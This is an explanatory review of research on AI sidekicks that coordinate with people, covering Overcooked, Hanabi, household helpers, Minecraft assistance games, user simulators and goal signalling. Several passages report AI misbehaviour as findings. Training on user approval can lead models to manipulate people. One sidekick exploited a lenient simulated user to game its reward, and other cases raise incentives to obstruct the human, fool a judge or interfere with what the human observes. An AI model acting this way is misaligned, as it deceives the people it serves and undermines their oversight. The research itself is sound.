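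Seventy-three people played with this sidekick and five other AI agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The sidekick scored significantly higher than all five, although it had never seen either kitchen and four of the others had trained in them. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. Its internal state contained a rough estimate of the partner's skill, and in one example this estimate changed what it did. With a skilled partner, it dropped its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to fill the other, but with a weak partner it walked to the fuller pot so that at least one soup would get made. The trial didn't compare the sidekick with human partners, so it doesn't show how close the sidekick comes to a good one.

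### When the AI is too fast

Strouse and colleagues noticed that people spend most of a game standing still, something a self-play agent rarely sees during training. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez, in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested how much the difference in speed matters by itself. They ran two experiments using a self-play agent with the same fixed policy. In one, it acted on every frame of the game. In the other, it paused between actions for intervals sampled from games between people. The Carnegie Mellon team recruited 436 people and analysed the results of 300.

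Roessling and colleagues divided the human–AI team's score by that of the better of two comparison teams, a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. A value above 1 would mean that the mixed team had beaten both. The value was 0.13 with the AI at full speed and 0.75 at human speed. Some of this increase comes from the comparison team. Pairs of AIs scored far higher than pairs of humans at full speed but only about the same at human speed, so the mixed team had a much lower score to match. They say that slowing the AI did not improve overall team performance. Even at human speed, mixed teams served fewer soups than human pairs (p = 0.04).

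The division of labour did improve. At full speed, the humans did more than the AI at every stage. At human speed, the AI took on more of the onions, while the humans did more of the plating and serving. The agent had trained only with partners as fast as itself, so a slow human was unfamiliar to it, and the result is partly due to that training.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build human slowness into the training partners instead. Their game is Lunar Lander, in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. Each simulated partner needs about 80 to 110 milliseconds to take in a situation and another 60 to 80 to press a button, and then has to recover before it can act again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. The exact limits vary from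 partner to partner, which gives the pool its variety.

So far, the evidence that this makes a better sidekick comes only from artificial partners. The new sidekick did about as well as Fictitious Co-Play with kinds of partners that neither had trained with. When Simmons and colleagues moved each sidekick from the kind of partner it had trained with to the other kinds, Fictitious Co-Play's average score fell from 280 to 233, while the new sidekick's rose from 203 to 267. But the slow partners were the hardest for every sidekick to work with, so a sidekick trained with them would almost certainly score higher with the others.

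People have taken part only in a small pilot study, in which 20 of them flew the spacecraft alone. They flew more like the slowed agents than the ordinary ones, but their flying was still clearly different from both. The key trial, in which 100 people would fly with each type of sidekick, has ethical approval but had not taken place as of the October 2026 paper.

### The partner people choose

A sidekick can raise the score even if people don't like playing with it. In the Fictitious Co-Play trial, people served about as many soups with an agent trained with a model that imitated human players as with one from a population of agents that had trained together, but they clearly preferred the agent trained with the human model.

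Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this directly in a simpler game. A person and an AI each steer a marker to intercept moving targets, which add different numbers of points to a team score. Either player can take a target that the other is already chasing. The researchers built five versions of the AI on the same planning program and analysed the choices of 287 people. Each person tried two versions and picked a favourite, once with at most 5 targets on the screen and once with at most 15.

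| AI partner | What it does | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Chases the best targets regardless of the human | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the human is heading for | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also stays in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses before choosing a new target | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

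With few targets, the Ignorant AI had the highest team score, with Omit close behind. With many targets, Omit scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Leaving the human's targets alone therefore lowered the team's score little, if at all, and made people about three times as likely to choose the AI. Performance and preference did conflict for the Bottom-Feeder, which people liked when targets were scarce even though it left the valuable ones to them.

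Neither the human's score nor the AI's helped to predict which partner people chose. They preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked it when the AI stole them. The people in this trial cared about their own part in the result, which the standard formulation of a sidekick's task ignores by giving both players the same reward no matter who earned it.

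### Does Overcooked test understanding or footwork?

A sceptic could argue, with a good deal of evidence, that Overcooked mostly rewards moving well in a tight space. The Fictitious Co-Play sidekick moved more than its rivals in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, where the chefs can't collide. One player complained that other partners got "stuck" until the player moved. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a trial with 40 people in which a new training method raised scores and reduced collisions per soup. A sidekick could achieve both by treating the human as a moving obstacle, without inferring the human's plans.

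Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work with people if a single agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 study found that self-play in many kitchens did produce agents that cooperated well with people, without any variety of partners. Again, general competence seems to account for a fair part of what looked like skill at cooperation.

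This doesn't explain all of the failures. Zhang and colleagues included that kind of agent in their human trial, and the sidekick that had also trained with varied partners beat it. Other failures have nothing to do with getting in the way. *PopGen* (2026) paired a self-play agent with simple programs that would each do only part of the job. When the partner would plate and serve soup but never fetch an onion, the self-play agent put no onions in the pot. When the partner would fill the pot but not start it cooking, the agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game and served nothing. An agent that had trained with varied partners supplied about five onions per game when the partner wouldn't fetch them, and sometimes started the pot itself when the partner wouldn't.

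The card game Hanabi is a cleaner test of private conventions than Overcooked, where players can also get in each other's way. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. Chirra and colleagues report that ordinary self-play agents scored 24.5 out of 25 with their training partners, 15.6 with agents from other runs, and 4.0 with a program that follows a set of hint conventions popular among human players. Private conventions are clearly a problem even when players don't have to move around each other.

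One response is to choose kitchens where moving around efficiently isn't enough. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which trains sidekicks to steer their partners, uses only kitchens where two independent routines would score badly, including Forced Coordination. In the 2019 trial, however, training with a cloned human worked less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens that depend most on a joint strategy. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a poor clone. They may be right, but the early human evidence is still weakest in the kitchens most relevant to the sceptic's objection.

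Overcooked V2 is harder in this respect, and Fictitious Co-Play does very badly on it. In the kitchen where self-play agents dropped from 172 points to 36, it scored 22 with its own training partner and 1 with a partner from another run. Chirra and colleagues instead had language models write the chef's policy as a computer program. Each model had up to two hours to test and revise its program, and could pair the program only with copies of itself. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions scored 196 together, almost the same as the 200 they scored with copies of themselves. Some of the programs signal which convention they will use, detect when the partner departs from it, and switch to another.

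In Hanabi, the models could also read a description of the human players' conventions. When paired with a program that followed those conventions, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 20.3 with the description and 14.9 without it. This is a promising shortcut for a sidekick, since people can often say how they like to do things. But all the partners in these tests were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

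### Helping in a simulated home

The goal in Overcooked is always to make soup, so the sidekick doesn't have to work out what the human wants. In a home, many different chores can start with the same steps. In a challenge called Watch-And-Help, the sidekick watches a recording of someone doing a chore in a simulated flat, then helps with the same chore. Even so, sidekicks that acted on a wrong guess about the goal sometimes undid work the other person had finished.

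*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) made the task harder by removing the recording. The sidekick has to work out the goal while the human is pursuing it, and start helping before it is sure. There are 661 possible goals, covering chores such as setting a table, filling a dishwasher and stocking a fridge. Some goals differ only in the number of plates, or in whether the plates go on the kitchen table or the coffee table.

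NOPA uses a neural network to propose 20 goals that fit what has changed in the flat so far. For each goal, a planning program predicts the human's next 15 steps. When the human does something that isn't in the prediction for a goal, NOPA drops that goal, and when no goals are left, the network proposes 20 more. This is rougher than Bayes' rule, but it avoids checking every possible goal at every step.

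The sidekick then looks for a useful piece of work, such as getting a plate onto the table. It scores each candidate roughly as

(share of the remaining goals that need it) × (steps it would save the human) − (steps it would take the sidekick) − (a penalty for disturbing the home).

Suppose fetching a plate would take the sidekick 10 steps and save the human 20. If 80% of the remaining goals need the plate, the score before the penalty is 16 − 10 = 6. If only 40% need it, the score is 8 − 10 = −2, and the sidekick does better to keep watching. The formula counts intermediate steps as well as final goals, so the sidekick can help without knowing where an object will end up. If the human clearly needs plates but might be laying either table, the sidekick hands them over instead of guessing which table. The penalty also gives the sidekick a reason to put back things that turn out not to be needed.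 Without it, the sidekick made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

When a program played the human, a sidekick that knew the goal from the start cut the number of steps by more than half. NOPA saved fewer steps, but it was faster than every other method that had to infer or guess the goal. Ten people then took part in 40 trials, some alone and some with a sidekick. NOPA again did better than a sidekick that acted on the single most likely goal and one that picked a goal at random. It helped people about as much as it had helped the program. The difference was not significant, though a real one could easily go undetected with only ten people. NOPA could see the whole flat at all times, an advantage no real robot would have.

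Language models did worse in *PARTNR* (Chang and colleagues, 2024), a larger household test from Meta. It gave people and simulated robots chores described in ordinary language, so the goal was known and the difficulty lay in dividing the work. People working with a robot controlled by a language model needed about 1.1 times as many steps as one person working alone, and about 1.5 times as many as two people working together. In tests without a human partner, the models completed about 30% of the chores, while people completed 93%. The models coordinated poorly, lost track of what they had already done and often failed to recover from mistakes. These 2024 models were far weaker than today's, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would do on the same test.

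## The Minecraft building sidekick: inferring one goal among 10^400

NOPA, the household sidekick, had only 661 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a task with too many possible goals to list. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a human and a sidekick build a house out of cubes, and only the human can see the plan. The game has around 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

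The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. At every step, each player can wait, move, break a block or place one. Counting every position and block type, there are over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. Both players see the whole site, but they cannot send messages. They also have unlimited blocks, so the sidekick can't help just by fetching materials.

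The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier Minecraft project. Houses have floors, walls and roofs, so a few blocks are evidence about where many others belong. Some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

### Scoring a house block by block

The score depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the site into the planned house. The reward at each step is the distance before the step minus the distance after it. A correct action therefore earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the subtraction the wrong way round.)

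Suppose the plan is three stone blocks in a row on the ground:

| Step | Human | Sidekick | Distance afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | |
| 1 | Places the left block | Waits | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | Moves | Adds a block beyond the end of the row | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | Breaks the extra block | Places the middle block | 1 | +2 |
| 4 | Places the right block | Waits | 0 | +1 |

The rewards add up to 3, the distance at the start. Any finished version of this row earns 3 points, whoever does the work, because repairing a mistake regains the point it lost. A good sidekick differs from a useless one in how quickly the row gets built. In training, each step of delay shrinks a reward by 5%, which makes the game above worth 2.71 points. If the sidekick had placed the middle block at step 2 while the human placed the right one, the game would have been worth 2.90. The reward doesn't penalize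 the human's effort, so any actions the human saves are a side effect of finishing sooner.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first held a model of the human fixed and used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method, to look for the best response to it. The sidekick plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to better results than expected. PPO has no separate step for working out the human's plan, so the sidekick has to learn both what the human is building and how to help from the score alone.

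PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. The simulated human in these tests, trained by behaviour cloning, completed 70.8% of a house alone, using 200 actions that placed or broke blocks. With the PPO sidekick, the pair completed 71.6%, the human used 203 actions, and the sidekick contributed 0.0% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noisy reward. The sidekick and the human share it, so the score after a sidekick's action depends heavily on what the human does, which the sidekick can influence only indirectly. Even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes loses points, and early guesses are mostly wrong. If a block has a 30% chance of being right and should otherwise not be there, placing it changes the score by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, while waiting loses nothing. In the early games, the sidekick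 learns most clearly that building loses points. If it then stops building, it gets no more evidence about which of its blocks would have been right.

One remedy was to reward the sidekick only for its own blocks, which removes the noise that the human's actions add to the reward. This change, an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block, and a network without memory together raised the sidekick's contribution to 7.2%. But the researchers warn that such a reward "could be dangerous". Under a shared reward, the human's blocks are worth as much to the sidekick as its own. With this one, the sidekick earns a point only if it places the block before the human does, so it can gain by preventing the human from building.

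### How AssistanceZero plans

AssistanceZero, the method that worked, separates predicting the plan from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search requires a way to determine what each move leads to and how good the result is. In chess the rules supply both, but here the next state depends on the human and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore adds two outputs to AlphaZero's two, one predicting the human's actions and the other predicting the plan. All four are based on the history of the game so far.

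| Output | What it gives | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How promising each of the sidekick's actions looks | To decide which actions to try first |
| Value | The total reward still to come | To judge a position without playing on to the end |
| Goal | The chance of each block type at each position in the plan | To estimate the reward for an action |
| Next human action | The chance of each action by the human | To imagine what the human will do |

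The network can handle 10^400 possible plans because its goal output gives ten probabilities for each of the 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers in all, rather than one probability for every plan. Separate probabilities cannot represent that two windows will either both be there or both be missing. But the score adds up position by position, so they are enough to calculate the expected reward for placing a block. The network recalculates them after every step, so a block in one corner can change its predictions for another.

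The search works much like the one in POMCoP, but at each history h it tries the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) ÷ (1 + N(h, a)),

where Q is the action's average result so far, π is the policy output, and, as in POMCoP, N counts past tries and c sets the balance. The program draws a human action from the fourth output, works out the new state and estimates the reward from the goal output. When a game runs off the edge of the tree, the program takes the network's value for that position instead of finishing the game with random moves. It runs 100 of these games per move in training and 20 in live play, then favours the actions it tried most often.

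When the human places a block in an imagined game, the program updates the goal probabilities before scoring the block, because the human's choice is evidence that the block belongs there. The sidekick's own choice isn't evidence of this, so the program scores its blocks with the probabilities from before the action. The predictions also change with each imagined human action, so the search can account for the benefit of waiting to see what the human does, which QMDP could not.

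Training alternates between playing games with the human model and adjusting the network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which has five terms:

- The policy term pulls the policy output towards the choices that the search made.
- The value term is the squared difference between the predicted reward and the discounted reward that actually followed.
- The goal term is large when the network gave a low probability to the blocks in the true plan.
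- The human-action term does the same for the action that the human actually took.
- The stability term keeps the goal predictions close to those the network made during the game, because otherwise it fitted itself too closely to the latest houses.

In a separate set of tests, removing the stability term cut the sidekick's contribution from 25% of the house to 18%. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps cut the contribution to about zero.

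Paired with the same cloned human as PPO, the AssistanceZero sidekick built 27% of the house. The human's actions fell from 200 to 158, and together they completed 79.8%. Switching off the search after training made no measurable difference, so the network had already learned what it could from the search.

No theorem guarantees this sort of success. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan and Bedaywi (2026) studied games in which the same pair interacts repeatedly. They proved that efficient algorithms can approach about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint policies would achieve, and that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. That limit applies to the worst case, and houses are far more regular than that.

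### Which simulated human makes the best training partner?

Training the sidekick took about 8 million steps of play, far more than people could supply, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models that could stand in for them. They trained two, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, only to build well from a plan the models could see. The PPO model was roughly Boltzmann-rational. They trained three more by behaviour cloning on recordings of five people building 18 houses in total. The people worked alone in half of the recordings, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the plan helped them. One model was trained on the first half, one on the second, and one on both.

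The last three used a method called piKL, which adds planning to a clone. The clone proposes likely human actions, and a tree search shifts the choice towards those that earn more reward. The designers can set how far the search can move the choice away from the clone's proposals.

| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with helper | House built after 10 min | After 20 min |
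|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, alone data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, helper data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, alone data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, helper data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 80% | 95% |

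The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person did. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the person's action, and an error of 6.85 to about 0.1%. The two models that only pursued reward therefore predicted people very poorly, and they also built much too fast. The clones predicted people best but built too slowly. A clone's small errors can add up and lead it into situations that the recordings it learned from don't cover.

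The piKL model that used both kinds of recording came close on both measures. The researchers achieved this by tuning how much the search influenced the model. More influence made the model build faster than people early on and predict them less well, while less influence made it too slow. They also trained a sidekick with each of the eight models and tested each sidekick with all eight. The piKL models produced the best sidekicks overall, and the two reward-only models produced the worst. This agrees with the evidence from Overcooked that a strong simulated partner can be a bad stand-in for a person.

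The chosen model, piKL, still plans as if the other player will do nothing. Any tendency to leave a job to the sidekick must therefore come from the clone, which learned about working with a helper from only nine recorded games.

### Results with simulated and real builders

The researchers compared AssistanceZero with two sidekicks based on imitation. The first resembled code-completion tools such as GitHub Copilot. It learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the plan, then took the actions it predicted with high confidence. The second started from the first and learned to copy the expert helper in the recordings. This is similar to supervised fine-tuning, a stage of chatbot training in which a model imitates good responses written by people.

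| Sidekick | Human actions | House completed | Built by the sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Imitates the expert helper | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

The piKL model played the human in this test, so the figures for building alone differ from those in the PPO comparison. AssistanceZero had also trained with this model, which gave it an advantage. The imitator was further handicapped by having only nine games with the expert to learn from. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve it, but that doesn't make up for so few examples. The result shows that planning with a human model can get much more out of a small set of recordings than copying can. It doesn't show how an imitator with thousands of examples would compare.

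The human study removed the first of these advantages. Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator and with an expert human helper, in varying order. None of the helpers could see the plan, and the participants didn't know which helper they had. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert.

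In one video on the project page of Laidlaw and colleagues, the human outlines a foundation and the sidekick digs out the inside. In another, the sidekick works out the shape of a roof from the first few blocks and continues building it while the human builds something else. In a third, the sidekick has made the walls one block too high. The human breaks one of the extra blocks, and the sidekick helps to break the rest. It does this without having been given a rule to follow corrections. The broken block is evidence that the plan has air there, which makes the neighbouring blocks in the top row more likely to be wrong too, and the sidekick earns a point for removing a wrong block.

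Participants particularly liked this response to corrections, but the expert still did clearly better. The study had only sixteen participants, so it gives a rough estimate of the size of the benefit.

### The case against training on human approval

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The first objection is that people can approve of something that doesn't help them. A model can therefore earn reward by misleading them, and experiments have found evidence of manipulation after training on user feedback. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true goal, so a wall in the wrong place loses a point even if the human approves of it.

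The second objection is that RLHF usually judges one response at a time, so when the AI is unsure what the human wants, a confident guess may score better than a question whose benefit comes later. A sidekick rewarded over the whole interaction has a reason to find out first what the human wants. It also has a reason to do the part of the job that the human isn't doing, unlike a program that predicts the human's next action.

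These two arguments are separate, and only the first is about approval. Developers could address much of the second by asking people to judge whole conversations instead of single responses, and several research groups have worked on training from preferences over many turns. The first objection would still apply, because this training would still rely on people's approval.

The Minecraft experiment doesn't test the first argument, because Laidlaw and colleagues ran only the imitation stage that comes before RLHF, not a full RLHF baseline. Their reasons are fair. The usual RLHF method compares single actions, but more than half of a helper's actions are just movement, and it's hard to say whether a step left was better than a step up. They add that imitation alone often brings language models close to the results of RLHF. But the imitator was never trained on approval, so its poor performance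 isn't evidence about the effects of approval. The game also offers little scope for deception, since both players can see every block.

The method also needs the true goal during training, both to calculate the reward and to teach the network to predict the plan. The program can check a house plan because it is a file, but someone who asks for help with a difficult letter has no such file. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a written description and a language model as judge instead. The sidekick would then have less to gain from fooling the human, but it could still gain by fooling the judge. They think this is less of a danger if the judge is as capable as the sidekick and knows the task. That is plausible, but the protection then depends on how good the judge is.

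Even a sidekick that shares the human's goals can have an incentive to interfere with what the human observes. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) identifies three such incentives in games where neither player can see everything. It also proves that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the sidekick's policy, taken as a whole, avoids such interference. AssistanceZero, however, finds a response to a fixed human model rather than an optimal pair. If the model is wrong, the sidekick may be well suited to the modeled human but not to the real one.

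### Training language models the same way

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how their method could work for language models. Chat messages would be the actions, and a written task would replace the house plan. One language model would play a human who has been given that task, and another would judge the finished conversation. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the code must pass. If the human couldn't see some of the tests, the sidekick would gain by fixing bugs the human had missed.

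Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built something very close to the programming version in *SWEET-RL*, though they don't call it an assistance game. The sidekick gets a short description of a function and has up to ten rounds to ask questions and submit its code. A simulated user who can see a correct version answers briefly, without writing code. The sidekick then earns 1 point or nothing, based on ten hidden tests. During training, a second model that can see the correct version scores each of the sidekick's turns, so a good question can earn credit before the final result. This raised success by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn training methods. With this training, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, matched or beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model of the time. All the users were simulated, in both training and evaluation.

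Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt at the chatbot version in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They took users' aims from real conversations and gave them to a simulated user and to the judges, but not to the sidekick, a small language model. They trained several copies of the sidekick that differed only in which simulated user they trained with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model further trained on real users' messages to chatbots.

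In the main test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two versions of the sidekick side by side and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the sidekick trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though its score with its own simulated user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. They preferred the sidekick trained with the more realistic simulator, which had learned from real users, 58% of the time. Using a larger model for the simulator helped with the more realistic one but brought no significant gain with the role-playing one.

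Tests with real people support the Minecraft finding that a more capable simulated human isn't necessarily a more realistic one. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes part of the problem to chatbots being too cooperative and orderly when they play users. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a sidekick that exploited this. The simulated user responded to vague questions, such as whether there was anything else to add, by revealing the next part of the goal. The sidekick soon learned to ask little else, and the researchers had to train it with a stricter user.

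Suh and colleagues don't settle the argument about approval. Their "true" goals were summaries a language model wrote after reading the conversations. Their human test measured which responses people preferred, so a sidekick that learned to please people without helping them could also have done well.

The sidekick can end up being trained on approval in other ways too. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to rate the sidekick privately as they talk and uses the ratings as the sidekick's reward, so it is again working for a simulated person's opinion. Gensyn's *Introducing CodeAssist* presents a programming demo as an application of assistance games, but the program learns when and how to help from the lines that users keep or delete, and a user who doesn't notice a bug will keep the line. The company reports no results.

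AssistanceZero doesn't transfer easily to language because its goal output needs a fixed set of positions to fill in, which a goal expressed in words doesn't have. People also revise their goals as they talk. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) handle this in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* by continually updating a list of written goals and their probabilities.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a sidekick that uses a similar list to decide when to ask a question, without any training. REVOIR simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus the burden on the user, is higher than that of acting now. In simulated cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of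 users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A system trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. In a separate question-answering test, REVOIR asked less and relied more on corrections when users could easily correct a wrong answer. The users were again simulated, though the researchers deliberately gave REVOIR a different user model from the one used to simulate them.

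## Two-shape block building: how a human can signal a goal through actions

The sidekicks described so far treat the human's actions as unintended clues. But a person who knows a sidekick is watching may choose actions partly for what they will reveal, like the human in the paperclip example. In research on assistance games, a literal human acts as if alone, and a pedagogic human chooses actions that teach. A literal sidekick assumes the human is literal, while a pragmatic sidekick expects the human to teach. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) combined the pedagogic human and the pragmatic sidekick in one assistance game.

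*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show the robot that it can. If the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the grass is off limits and then sees the human take the pavement, its conclusion depends on which kind of human it assumes. A literal robot, which assumes a literal human, raises its estimate to 67%. A pragmatic robot, which assumes a pedagogic human, becomes certain that the grass is off limits, because a pedagogic human would otherwise have crossed it.

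### The literal sidekick's ceiling

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyses a building game with the same structure. A human and a robot sidekick take turns placing four blocks. The human wants either an upside-down T (a row of three blocks with the fourth on top of the middle one) or an L (a tower of three with the fourth beside its base). The human doesn't mind where the shape stands or which way it faces, so the first block gives no evidence about the goal. The sidekick places the second block on top of the first, since both shapes need one there. The human then places the third block and the sidekick places the last. These two blocks go on either side of the first block for the T, or one on top of the tower and one beside its base for the L.

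Let b be the sidekick's belief in the T before the third block. A literal human who wants the T will certainly put that block at the side. One who wants the L can start with either block, and so puts it at the side half the time. If the human does put it at the side, Bayes' rule gives

new belief in the T = b × 1 ÷ (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b ÷ (1 + b).

With b = 0.25, the new belief is 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4. The L still seems more likely, so the sidekick puts the last block on top and finishes an L. A human who foresees this might put the third block on top instead, but then the literal sidekick is sure that the goal is the L and adds the side block. Whenever b is below one third, the pair build an L no matter what the human does.

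A more careful human wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes the human makes no mistakes. The limit exists because the only good move for the T is also a good move for the L. More generally, suppose k moves are best for the true goal, and all of them are among the m moves best for a rival goal. A literal sidekick's belief in the true goal can then never exceed mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)).

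### Removing the ceiling with one round of best responses

The paper's solution uses four models of the players, each of which responds to the one before:

- **H0** is the literal human, who acts as if alone.
- **R1** is the literal sidekick, which assumes that the human is H0. It is Boltzmann-rational, so it sometimes makes mistakes.
- **H2** is the pedagogic human, who predicts how R1 will react and chooses with that in mind.
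- **R3** is the pragmatic sidekick, which assumes that the human is H2. Only R3 plays the real game. The other three exist only in its calculations.

A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. With b = 0.25 and a moderately random R1 (with its constant set to 1), H2 faces these prospects:

| Human's block | Chance that R1 adds a side block | Expected points if the goal is the T | Expected points if the goal is the L |
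|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the T does better starting with the side block, while one who wants the L does better starting with the top block, because it rules out the T and leaves R1 certain that the goal is the L. R3 can therefore reason that a human who wanted the L would have started at the top. When R3 sees a side block, it assigns probability 1 to the T and finishes building it.

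The reasoning relies on R1's occasional mistakes. If R1 always took its best action, the pair would end up with an L after either block, and H2 would have no reason to prefer one to the other. As R1 becomes less random, H2's advantage from choosing the right signal shrinks exponentially when b is below one third. The paper assumes H2 is perfectly rational, so even a tiny advantage decides the choice. Real people won't calculate such differences, so they would have to find the convention natural. The paper compares the convention to a Schelling focal point, a choice that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting.

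### When one action is enough

The theorem requires two conditions. Every goal must have its own signalling actions, which H2 would not choose for any other goal. The pair must also be able to earn as much reward while signalling as they could have if the sidekick had known the goal from the start. When both conditions hold and the players are perfectly rational, H2 and R3 form an optimal pair, and no further levels are needed. They are optimal because they do as well as a pair whose sidekick already knows the goal, and no pair can do better than that. Since the reward is shared, neither player could gain by switching to another policy.

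QMDP usually wrongly assumes that the goal will be clear after the next step, but in these games the assumption is true. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and sidekick actions.

These conditions are hard to meet. The paperclip example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fails the second, because the human gives up 0.02 in reward to send the signal. The Minecraft building game fails the first, because about 20,000 actions are too few to give each of 10^400 houses its own action. The paper leaves to future work the case where a signal only narrows down the goal.

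The "corrigible" in the title means that the human can steer the sidekick to any goal on its list, whatever the sidekick believed at the start. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, a thesis on the same method, calls this being "responsive to correction". AI safety researchers often mean more by the word. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, for instance, treats deference and keeping the off switch accessible as aims separate from the task. The block-building result doesn't cover either aim, and the human can't ask for a shape that isn't on the list.

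The paper's experiment is a set of calculations with no human participants. It compares how strongly R1 and R3 believe the goal is the T after the human places a side block, across different starting beliefs and degrees of human rationality. As the human becomes more rational, R1's belief levels off at the ceiling while R3's approaches certainty, even from a starting belief of 1%. With b = 0.25 and the human's constant set to 5, R3's belief is about 0.86 and R1's is just under 0.4. The calculations confirm the algebra, but they assume a human who behaves like H2.

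### Combining actions with words

A human who can speak doesn't need a convention about blocks, but spoken instructions often leave things out. CLIPS, the program in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, treats the human's words and actions as evidence about a single plan. Its modelled human works out a joint plan for both players, carries out one half and expects the sidekick to carry out the other. From time to time, the human picks a few important steps from the plan and puts them into words. For each possible goal and plan, CLIPS calculates

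new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the human's action under that plan) × (probability of the human's words under that plan).

For the last factor, CLIPS lists the commands that could come from the plan, and a language model estimates how likely each one is to produce the words the human used. In an invented example, two goals start out equally likely. The human's step has a probability of 0.8 under the first goal and 0.2 under the second, and the human's words have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The step alone would raise the probability of the first goal from 50% to 80%, the words alone would raise it to 75%, and both together would raise it to 92%.

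CLIPS doesn't use its own actions as evidence about the human. A sidekick that did might infer from its own inactivity that the human wanted something that required no help.

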